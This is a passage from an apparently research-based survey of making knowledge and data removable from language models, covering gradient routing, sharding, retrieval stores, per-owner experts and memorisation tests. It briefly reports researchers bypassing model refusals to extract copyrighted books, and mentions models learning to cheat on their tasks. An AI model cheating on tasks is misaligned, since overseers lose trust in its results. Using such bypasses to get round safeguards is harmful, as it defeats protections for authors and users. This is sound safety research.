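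The masked model might have resisted the attack partly because it was slightly worse at everything. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their loss on general subjects matched the masked model's. Undoing the masking still took about as long as undoing the weak filter, but the masked model regained biology faster at the start, which suggests that the deletion had removed part of the knowledge only superficially.

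In its strict form, the method removes knowledge well but leaves little of it for trusted users. Their version of the model, which keeps the reserved parameters, had a compute ratio of only 0.15 on biology, well below what a medical researcher would want. Reserving more neurons and masking fewer gradients raised this to 0.70, but also raised the ratio after deletion to 0.12, compared with 0.05 for filtering.

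### How auxiliary modules work

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio and working with Anthropic, designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to serve both kinds of user. Every layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. GRAM keeps one large MLP as the core and places $N-1$ small ones beside it, one for each subject the developer wants to control. The output of the layer is the sum of the MLPs that are on:

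$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the core, and $m_1$ is always 1. For every other module, $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The network does not learn to choose between modules, because the label of each training batch settles the matter:

- An auxiliary batch comes from one of the controlled subjects. The core and that subject's module predict the text together, and the module always learns from it. The core and the other shared parameters learn from it only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$, the auxiliary spread.
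- A core batch contains general text. The core predicts it and learns from it. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, the core robustness, the program also switches on one module at random, which then predicts and learns too.

A larger auxiliary spread improves performance but weakens isolation. In tests on children's stories with a 26-million-parameter model, raising the spread from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on core topics and from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics, but also raised it from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. After fine-tuning on the removed topics, their ratio was 0.78 with a spread of 0 and 0.97 with a spread of 1, so deleting the module had achieved almost nothing at the higher setting.

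Core robustness affects how well the core works with and without the modules. At 0, the modules never process general text during training and interfere with the core, which scores 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module on. At 1, the core always trains with a module on and comes to depend on it, so its score drops to 0.79 when the developer deletes all the modules. Intermediate values give about 0.93 with or without a module. Roland and colleagues recommend 0.3 to 0.5 for the auxiliary spread and 0.2 to 0.5 for core robustness. They used a spread of 0.5 in their main experiment, so about half of the batches on virology or nuclear physics still changed the core.

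### Comparison with filtering, adapters and unlearning

There is a simpler way to get a restricted subject into a separate part, which is to train a model on filtered data and add the subject afterwards. Roland and colleagues call this model branching. Fine-tuning a complete copy for each subject leaves the developer with several large models to store and run. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids that by freezing each weight matrix $W$ and learning a small addition to it:

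$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices whose shorter dimension is the rank. In a model with 800 million parameters, a 1,600 by 6,400 matrix has about 10 million entries, and a rank-128 adapter for it has about 1 million. The developer attaches the adapter for trusted users and leaves it off for everyone else.

The researchers first compared the methods on two million children's stories. The controlled topics were alien encounters, deadlines, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Each figure below is an average over five versions of the model, one with none of these topics and four with one topic each. The last column gives the ratio after fine-tuning on the removed topics.

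| Method | Core topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model that has read stories on 44 other topics can predict most of the words in a story about aliens, which is why the ratio is as high as 0.78 for a topic the model never saw. Deleting the alien module still changes what GRAM writes. Given an opening in which a boy hears a whirring sound outside before dawn, GRAM with the module on continued with a small glowing alien. After the module was deleted, it wrote that the boy saw tiny robots working in the fields.

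In the more realistic experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and the same amount of code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They included papers on unrelated subjects in the general data so that a higher loss would reflect missing knowledge rather than an unfamiliar format. Each module had 49 million parameters, so the four together made the stored model about a quarter larger.

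Filtering, GRAM and LoRA performed about equally on every measure, including resistance to fine-tuning on the removed subjects. MaxEnt, which was applied to the finished model, seemed to work at first, but the same fine-tuning reversed most of its effect. Filtering took five training runs to produce the five versions, while each of the other methods used the compute of one. In a few sample sentences, deleting a module raised the loss mainly on specialist words such as "fission" and "latency" and hardly at all on the words around them. A developer can also weaken a module without deleting it. Multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1 preserved part of the skill and did not affect general performance.

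### Capability profiles

The developer can switch each of the $N-1$ modules on or off independently, so one training run yields $2^{N-1}$ combinations, which Roland and colleagues call capability profiles. Four modules give 16 profiles, and twenty, the most they tried, would give over a million. Filtering would need a separate training run for each profile.

The formula gives the number of possible combinations, but they are not guaranteed to work. In most tests, at most one module was on. When the researchers switched on all four in the 800-million-parameter model, it predicted virology text as well as it had with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on. Switching on all four LoRA adapters made the model worse in every category. The researchers do not know why modules combine better than adapters. In the story experiment, raising the number of controlled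 topics from 4 to 20 left core and retained performance nearly unchanged, at about 0.9, and made removal slightly less complete.

A developer who needs only a public model and one or two expert versions has less reason to prefer GRAM. An adapter performs about as well in that case, leaves pre-training unchanged apart from the filter, and can be trained after the base model is finished. The architecture of the removable part seems to matter little. When Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as adapters, and trained small MLPs the way they had trained the adapters, the results depended on the training procedure. They add that their experiments favoured adapters, because an adapter can absorb 40 million tokens but might lack the capacity for far more text on each subject.

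### When half the labels are missing

GRAM has its clearest advantage when labels are scarce. Roland and colleagues dropped half of the labels at random and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, so the base model learned it. GRAM instead turned on every module for unlabelled batches and updated all the parameters. After all the modules were deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text it scored 0.96, slightly below their 0.99.

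The proposed explanation is an effect that Cloud and colleagues named absorption. Labelled examples first make the module useful for predicting text on its subject. The module then helps to predict unlabelled documents on the same subject, which leaves a smaller error for the rest of the network to learn from, and the new knowledge collects in the module too.

Some direct evidence supports this. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one of the many numbers that each layer passes to the next. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. An older modular design called DEMix, in which only one module per layer works on each document, did not show this effect in their tests. That fits the explanation, because a module that is switched off cannot help with an unlabelled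 document.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much leaks past the masks. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part meant to hold Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The leak also shrank as the model grew from 8 million parameters to 64 million, which is encouraging given Rathi and Radford's worry about the documents a filter misses.

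They also looked at the gradients from text in the finished model, with all masking off. Spanish stories mostly changed the Spanish parameters, as absorption predicts. But the ordinary parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size cannot be the whole explanation.

The figure of 0.60 comes with caveats. To get good results, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from a tenth of the ordinary MLP's size to an eightieth. They reported only the version with every module deleted, so the experiment does not show how well the expert versions performed. Labels missing at random are also easier to cope with than the errors a real classifier makes. A classifier trained on journal papers might miss every forum post on the same subject, leaving the module with no labelled forum posts to learn from. The researchers list this kind of error among their open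 questions.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every size. With all three methods, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, and fine-tuning recovered less of the difference. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models still did better than the smaller ones in absolute terms, which was also true of Rathi and Radford's filtered models.

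Resistance to fine-tuning grew with model size partly because of how the test was designed. The attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject, which was around a fifth of what the 50-million-parameter model had trained on for each subject but only 0.2% of what the 5-billion-parameter model had. An attacker given more tokens for larger models would presumably have done better.

The largest GRAM model also does clearly better on virology than the trend predicts. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in training procedure. Each training step adds up gradients from many small batches. In the smaller GRAM models, all the batches in a step came from the same category, which weakened the modules, so they compensated by sampling the controlled subjects three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they mixed the categories within each step, which removed the weakness,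 but kept the extra sampling.

A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. Mixing the categories raised the figure for the retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the figure for the removed ones at about 0.70. A dotted line on the graph marks the researchers' guess at the correct value for 5 billion parameters, but nobody has run that model. They also trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, so the evidence is weakest at the sizes most relevant to developers of large models.

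### Overlapping subjects and later training

Separation works best when the subjects have little in common. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Deleting a module will not remove that knowledge if it is stored in the core, but storing it in the module means that the public version loses it. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing might handle this trade-off better than filtering, because it could isolate a narrower set of skills, but they do not claim that it avoids the conflict.

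Partial separation can still help with later corrections. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for anywhere from none to all of the training steps. They then applied ordinary unlearning to each model without deleting anything. For the same amount of biology forgotten, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much of their other knowledge under two unlearning methods, including RMU. Under a third method, the advantage was only 1.3-fold and the results overlapped. A developer could therefore combine separation during training with later unlearning, though the researchers did not test whether this made the unlearning last longer.

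Nobody has reported what happens to a GRAM model during instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which might spread the isolated knowledge back into the core. Its results are also all in terms of loss, and the models were too small for exams on dangerous knowledge to mean much. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, fill part of both gaps with a related method called REX. It starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, known as experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. The method has four main steps:

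1. Copy the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training so that hazardous text changes only the copies, while general text has to manage without them.
3. Delete the copies and clean up what remains with a light dose of RMU.
4. Put the copies back for post-training, then delete them again before release.

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, during 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning. With RMU, the best of the nine, the model's score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. With REX, it rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. This is good evidence that separation can survive a developer's own post-training. It is weaker evidence that separation would survive fine-tuning of the public copy, because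 the hazardous experts were attached during the training and could absorb what the model relearned, and a downloaded copy does not include them.

REX also shows that developers can use routing on a model that has already been pre-trained. Ward, Hu and colleagues also used it in post-training (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026). They applied it to adapters on models with up to 32 billion parameters, to keep the models from learning to cheat on their tasks.

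It is unclear whether companies will adopt any of this for pre-training. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Roland and colleagues concede that GRAM would considerably complicate a production system. Their modules also suit a handful of broad subjects that the developer chooses before training. A newspaper might want only one article removed, and Ghosal and colleagues use masks over individual neurons to make removal that precise.

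## Making individual training data removable

Requests to remove training data usually concern particular data rather than a subject as broad as virology. For example, a patient may withdraw consent for the use of one scan, or a publisher's licence to supply its archive may expire. These requests arrive after training, when the developer can no longer leave the data out. Deleting the stored files is easy but does not change a model already trained on them.

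### What data-protection law requires

Article 17 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people a right to erasure (the "right to be forgotten"). An organisation must erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" if, for example, it processed the data unlawfully, or the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for using it. Exceptions include freedom of expression and research that erasure would seriously impair. The right covers only personal data, so a newspaper that wants an article withdrawn would normally have to rely on copyright or a contract.

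*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), an influential paper, states that the law mandates "reasonable steps" towards erasure. In Article 17, that phrase applies only when an organisation has made the data public and must tell others who are processing it about the request. The duty to erase is not limited to reasonable steps.

Article 17 does not mention trained models, so how it applies to them depends largely on whether they contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the law across Europe, addressed this question at the Irish regulator's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that regulators cannot assume that every model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data used in training,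 or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. If a developer used personal data unlawfully, regulators choose a proportionate response. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists fines, erasure of part or all of the dataset, and an order to retrain the model.

The EDPB's test concerns what people can get out of a model. Exact unlearning is a stricter standard, because it also rules out influence that nobody can detect. A developer might therefore satisfy a regulator without exact unlearning, but would need good evidence that extraction is very unlikely.

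### Retraining only the affected part

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), makes exact unlearning cheaper by limiting how much of the system any one example can affect:

1. Divide the training data at random into shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. Divide each shard into slices. Train a separate model on each shard, starting with one slice and adding the others one at a time, and save the model's parameters before each addition.
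3. To answer a query, run all the models and combine their answers, for instance by majority vote.
4. To delete an example, go back to the parameters saved before its slice was added and retrain that one model without the example.

Suppose that there are 20 equal shards and no slices. One deletion means retraining one model, which costs 5% of a full run. If the developer collects $n$ random requests and handles them together, the expected share of the training to repeat is

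$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{n}$$

Ten deletions processed together affect about eight different shards, and retraining those shards takes 40% of the compute of a full training run. Processing the deletions one at a time would take 50%. Sixty deletions processed together take 95%, so sharding saves almost nothing.

Slicing saves only a modest amount of retraining because each stage trains on all the slices so far. The late stages therefore take longest, and nearly every deletion requires repeating them. With 50 slices and the same number of passes through the data at each stage, an average deletion repeats about two-thirds of the shard's training. This reduces the retraining for one deletion from 5% to 3.4% of a full run, but requires storing 1,000 sets of parameters.

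Bourtoule and colleagues tested this arrangement of 20 shards and 50 slices on classifiers. For records of customers' purchases, it handled eight removal requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. For photographs of house numbers, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the right answer appeared among the model's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often.

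The loss occurs because each model learns only from its own shard. Bourtoule and colleagues expect the greatest loss on complex tasks with few examples of each category, and language is an extreme case. If ten documents mentioned an obscure fact, they would end up in about eight of the 20 shards. The other twelve models would never see the fact and could outvote the eight that had. Each model would also learn grammar and reasoning from only a twentieth of the text, and answering any question would require running all 20 models.

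Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNet to about two points. This approach is less useful for a language model, because most of the text people might want removed is in the pre-training corpus, which shards used only for later training would not cover.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that SISA's guarantee also requires deletion requests not to depend on the models that the developer has released. A request made because a chatbot revealed someone's address does not meet this condition. The paper obtains guarantees for such requests by choosing the contents of each shard independently of the others.

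### Keeping removable data outside the shared weights

A developer can avoid retraining by never training the model on text that someone might withdraw. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain text and permissively licensed code. They put riskier material, such as news and copyrighted books, in a separate store that the model retrieves from when generating text.

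For every token in the store, the system keeps a list of 2,048 numbers that represents the preceding words. Before each prediction, it finds the stored passages that most resemble the current one and looks at which tokens followed them. It then mixes this evidence with the model's own prediction:

$$P(y\mid x)=\lambda\,P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{store}}(y\mid x)$$

As soon as the developer deletes an individual passage from the store, that passage cannot contribute to any later prediction, though copies or quotations of it elsewhere may still do so.

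The researchers measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is lower for better models. On eight kinds of text that were mostly missing from its training data, SILO's average perplexity was 19.0 without the store and 12.0 with it. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on high-risk text, averaged 11.3. SILO with the store did better than Pythia on news, at 8.0 against 12.0, and worse on books, at 17.4 against 12.6. The comparison favours SILO somewhat, because SILO had a store of the same kind of text for each test and Pythia had none.

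Min and colleagues traced most of the remaining gap to the trained network having learned too little about these kinds of text. A store can supply a relevant passage, but the network's weights don't learn from it. The store also takes up a lot of space. At two bytes per number, its lists for a billion tokens would take about 4 terabytes before compression, and a modern corpus is many times larger than that.

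Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, do train on the removable data, but try to store what is specific to each example in an external memory. Their method, MUNKEY, classifies images. Each training image has an entry in the memory with a fixed key, which describes what the image looks like, and a token, which the network adjusts during training. The network learns from the image and the token together, but the training program sometimes hides one of them so that the network does not rely entirely on either. To classify a new image, the system finds the entries with the most similar keys and uses their tokens. To forget an image, the developer deletes its entry.

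MUNKEY deletes images almost instantly, whereas the other methods tested on the same CIFAR-10 photographs took between 106 and 1,941 seconds. After 10% of the images had been deleted, MUNKEY classified 92.6% of new images correctly, compared with 92.4% for a MUNKEY model retrained without them. But the main network did train on the deleted images and may have kept traces of them. Laguna and colleagues describe the separation as a tendency built into the design rather than a formal guarantee. They tested MUNKEY only on image classifiers, with datasets of up to roughly 100,000 images, so it is unclear whether it would work for text.

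### Giving each data owner a separate expert

Some owners will not hand over their data. A hospital, for example, may be forbidden to share patient records, or may want to withdraw them when an agreement ends. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets each owner train part of a mixture-of-experts model on its own computers.

All the owners start from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters. Each one adds a second expert to every layer and trains it on their own data, while the public expert and the shared parts of the network stay frozen. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same public one, the developer can later combine the new experts without joint training. Each owner also trains a list of numbers that the router uses to choose which tokens to send to that owner's expert. To withdraw an owner's data, the developer removes that owner's expert and list.

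The full FlexOlmo model has 37 billion parameters, with one public expert and seven trained on simulated private collections, such as news, code and academic papers. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert made it worse at writing news and barely affected unrelated tasks. Shi and colleagues also compared a smaller FlexOlmo model, with four experts, to an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the combined data. FlexOlmo scored 47.8 and the ordinary model 46.3 for the same compute. The ordinary model scored 51.5 with twice the compute, which it needed to get through all the data.

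Shi and colleagues state that removing an expert guarantees complete removal of its data. This is true only if the same text doesn't appear in anyone else's collection, and they designed their datasets not to overlap. For the best-scoring version, they also tuned the router after combining the experts. The tuning used only public documents, but they picked those that most resembled the private data and adjusted every expert's routing together. A withdrawn owner's data could therefore still slightly influence how the router uses the remaining experts. A developer who needs a strict guarantee can skip the tuning, which lowers the average score by about one point.

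To remove one patient's data, a hospital would also have to retrain its whole expert, and training each expert in the experiment took 50 billion tokens.

### Removing one article from a shared network

Ghosal and colleagues give each of Wikipedia's 6 million articles its own combination of neurons, because a separate expert for each would be impractical. Each layer of their one-billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons, which are always on, and 8,000 others, called sinks. Each article uses 100 sinks, chosen by a random-number generator seeded with the article's title. About 75,000 articles therefore use each sink, but any two articles have on average only 1.25 sinks in common.

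No one labels which facts belong in the sinks. If a fact appears in only one article, the shared neurons start to learn it, but training on every other article also changes those neurons and interferes with that learning. The article's sinks are active for only a small fraction of the other articles, so they learn the fact with less interference. They then absorb it, much as modules do in gradient routing, and the shared neurons' partial memory of it fades. A fact that many articles repeat is reinforced often enough to stay in the shared neurons.

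To test removal, the researchers turned facts from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions. They divided the probability the model gave to the right answer by the average it gave to plausible wrong ones, adjusting for length. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, this ratio fell towards zero for most facts found only in the removed article. Facts that other articles shared were largely unaffected. The model could still answer some questions about facts stated only in the removed article, but so could a model retrained without it, evidently by inference. Removal did not measurably reduce general ability. The model averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

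The method also worked for a larger body of text. Given the opening sentence about Mr and Mrs Dursley, a model went on to mention Hogwarts when the sinks for the Harry Potter books were on, and wrote about a city council meeting when they were off. When the researchers fine-tuned the version with the sinks off using part of the books, it relearned them about as slowly as a model that had never seen them. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books after training lost the effect of the unlearning within ten steps of fine-tuning.

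A developer can keep an article's sinks off in two ways. The experiments used the milder one, in which the system never activates that combination of neurons. The knowledge stays in the weights, so if the model is public, anyone with the code and the article's title could turn the sinks back on. The other way is to set those neurons' parameters to zero permanently. But other articles use the same neurons, and about 55 such deletions would remove half the pool. Permanent removal therefore looks practical for a few articles but not for a steady stream of requests.

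The developer must also decide before training what counts as a source, because they can later remove only whole sources, not arbitrary facts. If two newspapers named the same whistleblower, deleting one article would leave the name in the model, as would retraining without that article. A person who appears in 40 documents would have to find and withdraw all 40 to be removed from the model. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested models larger than 1 billion parameters or tried to preserve the separation through post-training.

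| Design | What the developer can remove | Guarantee | Cost in quality | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | Any training example | Exact, if requests do not depend on the model | Under 2 points on simple tasks, 19 on ImageNet | Image classifiers |
| SILO | Any text in the store | Exact for the store | Perplexity of 12.0 against 11.3 | 1.3 billion parameters |
| MUNKEY | Any training image | None | None measured | Image classifiers |
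| FlexOlmo | One owner's whole dataset | Exact without joint router tuning | Up to 3.7 points against training on all the data together | 37 billion parameters |
| Neuron masks | One source defined before training | None, but close to retraining in tests | None measured | 1 billion parameters, 6 million articles |

### Proving that the data is gone

An owner may want evidence that the developer has removed the data, but the weights cannot provide it. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different parameters, and Bourtoule and colleagues add that runs on different data can produce the same ones. They offer the procedure as evidence instead, because a model retrained correctly under SISA never saw the deleted example. This assumes the developer is honest, and an owner who doubts this would need access to the training records or an auditor who has it.

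Approximate unlearning on request starts from a model that did see the data, so its procedure proves much less. Some methods offer a statistical guarantee instead. In the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, $U$ is the unlearned model, $R$ is a model retrained without the data, and for every set $S$ of possible parameters

$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[R\in S]+\zeta$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. If $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\zeta$ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. For neural networks, developers can obtain such guarantees by fine-tuning on the remaining data while adding random noise. The mathematics is closely related to differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example during training.

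Without a guarantee, a developer has to rely on tests. Membership inference uses a model's confidence to estimate whether it trained on a given example. Laguna and colleagues compared the model's confidence on each example with that of 64 reference models and computed a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the attack does no better than guessing. A score well below 0.5 is also a bad sign, because it means that the model's relative confidence is lower on the deleted examples than on ones it has never seen. One post-hoc method scored 0.37 on images of skin disease. Even a score of 0.5 shows only that this attack found nothing, and the retraining experiments on finished models showed that a different attack can bring back a lot.

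Approximate unlearning is also imprecise when used to remove a single article. When Ghosal and colleagues applied gradient ascent and a related method to one Wikipedia article, the model lost facts from similar articles about as fast as facts from the target. But these methods can target one person's details across many documents, and they work on models whose developers never planned for removal, including nearly every model now in use.

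Separate experts are the most convincing option for a few large owners with contracts, because the guarantee is simple and the largest test used a model of useful size. A store suits text that changes often or that the model mainly needs to look up. Neuron masks come closest to what a newspaper would want for a single article, but the newspaper would have to accept test results instead of proof. None of these designs helps a private person much if they are mentioned in scattered places across the web, unless someone can first find every mention.

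### Data that owners make unlearnable

An owner who does not expect developers to honour requests can alter the data before releasing it. In one common approach, the owner adds noise too faint for people to notice, chosen to make the training loss as low as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\,\min_{\theta}\sum_i L(\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\quad\text{with each } \delta_i \text{ kept small}$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $\delta_i$ the noise. A model trained on these images can reach a low loss by relying on the noise, but it then does badly on images without it. In another approach, used mainly on images, researchers choose noise that maximizes the loss. Text is harder to protect this way because readers notice a changed word more easily than a slightly changed pixel.

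The protection is weak because the owner cannot control how others train. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 187 papers on unlearnable data and unlearning, report that common training algorithms and routine alterations to the training images often defeat it. Someone who has trained on protected data can also use unlearning to remove the effect of the noise. Formal guarantees exist only for models whose parameters fall within a specified range, and the owner cannot ensure that someone else's model will meet that condition. Even when it does, the guarantee can considerably underestimate how much the model might learn. Unlearnable data may discourage a careless scraper, but the owner cannot strengthen the protection on copies already taken.

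## Reducing verbatim memorisation

Some owners want their text out of a model altogether, but many object mainly to the model reciting it. A developer can try to prevent recitation while still training on the text, so that the model learns what an article says without being able to reproduce its exact wording. Developers have four main ways to attempt this during pre-training: removing repeated text, skipping some tokens when calculating the loss, limiting how much any one piece of text can change the weights, or collecting memorised text in neurons that they later delete.

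### Testing for recitation

The usual test for verbatim memorisation gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 37 words). Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe this as the most common procedure in both research and developers' release reports. In its simplest form, the model always picks its most probable next token, so the test gives a yes-or-no result for each passage.

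Models in everyday use choose among the probable tokens at random, and the same prompt can lead to different continuations. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of an exact recital. For a passage with an opening of $a$ tokens and a continuation of $j$ tokens, it is

$$p = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

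If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole continuation is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Most earlier work accepted only exact matches, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes, but a copy with a few words changed may matter just as much to an author.

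A match is evidence of memorisation only if the model would be unlikely to produce the same words without having trained on them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this by running the test on text that a model could not have seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation came from predictable text. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one supposedly unseen passage that the model completed turned out to be in the training data.

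The test can also miss some memorised passages, because in many products the model reads retrieved documents before the user's text. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, placed such documents before 50,000 passages from the web and tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The extra text reduced recitation overall, but the models could still recite most of the passages they had memorised most strongly, and they could recite a few passages only when the extra text was present. The extra text affected the results less when the models were given a longer opening from the passage.

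### What recent tests found

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, and it wrote out nearly all of the Harry Potter book when given the opening few words. Release reports usually give an average recitation rate, which one such book among millions of documents would hardly change.

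Much memorised text is also very unlikely to be generated. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author that was not in Llama 3.1 70B's training data. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book were more probable, given the words before them, than anything original in the newer one. But only 12.3% of the older book would be generated word for word, with 95% certainty, within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the rest would take around $10^{21}$ attempts. The 12.3% figure is the relevant one for a company worried about its chatbot's output. The 68.5% figure could matter in court, because a German ruling, under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote, held that text memorised inside a model can itself infringe copyright.

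Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. In their best runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with the requests, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank the companies. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

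Fine-tuning may lead a model to reproduce more memorised text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, a figure that people now want to cite in lawsuits. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper argues that the measurement is invalid. It counts matches of only five words, pools them over 100 outputs for each excerpt, and uses prompts that summarise the passage, so a model could reassemble some of the wording from the prompt. The experiments also did not test books published after the models' training. In one control, a model fine-tuned on synthetic stories "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the study describes as near-zero extraction.

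Cooper objects to the study's coverage figures but accepts that it found genuine unbroken matches hundreds of words long. Earlier work had also used fine-tuning to extract news articles from ChatGPT. A model's refusal to recite text therefore has the same weakness as its refusal to discuss weapons, because the refusal leaves the underlying material in the model.

### Deduplication

A model is much more likely to memorise text that it sees many times, and web pages often repeat one another. A news agency's story may appear on hundreds of sites, each with its own headline, advertisements and footer. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) cites Kandpal and others (2022) for the finding that duplicates amplify memorisation, and lists larger models and larger vocabularies as further causes.

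Deduplication removes the extra copies before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2021) tested two methods. The first removes whole documents that are near-duplicates of others, which software typically finds by checking whether two documents share enough short word sequences. The second deletes any string of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, so it also catches a paragraph quoted inside an otherwise original page.

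They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on a web corpus in its original form and after each treatment. Both treatments reduced memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms this on the same models, but points out that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text must be imperfect. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate, and any text outside the chosen definition stays in the corpus.

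Developers adopted deduplication quickly. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), every larger language model then publicly known, apart from GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, either used some form of it or came with too little information to tell. The book results therefore come from an industry that already knew about the problem. Even after deduplication, text from a famous novel remains in the training data through excerpts, quotations, reviews and differently formatted editions.

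### The goldfish loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, leave the text in place and change what the model learns from it. Their goldfish loss ignores a fixed selection of tokens:

$$L_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \,\log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

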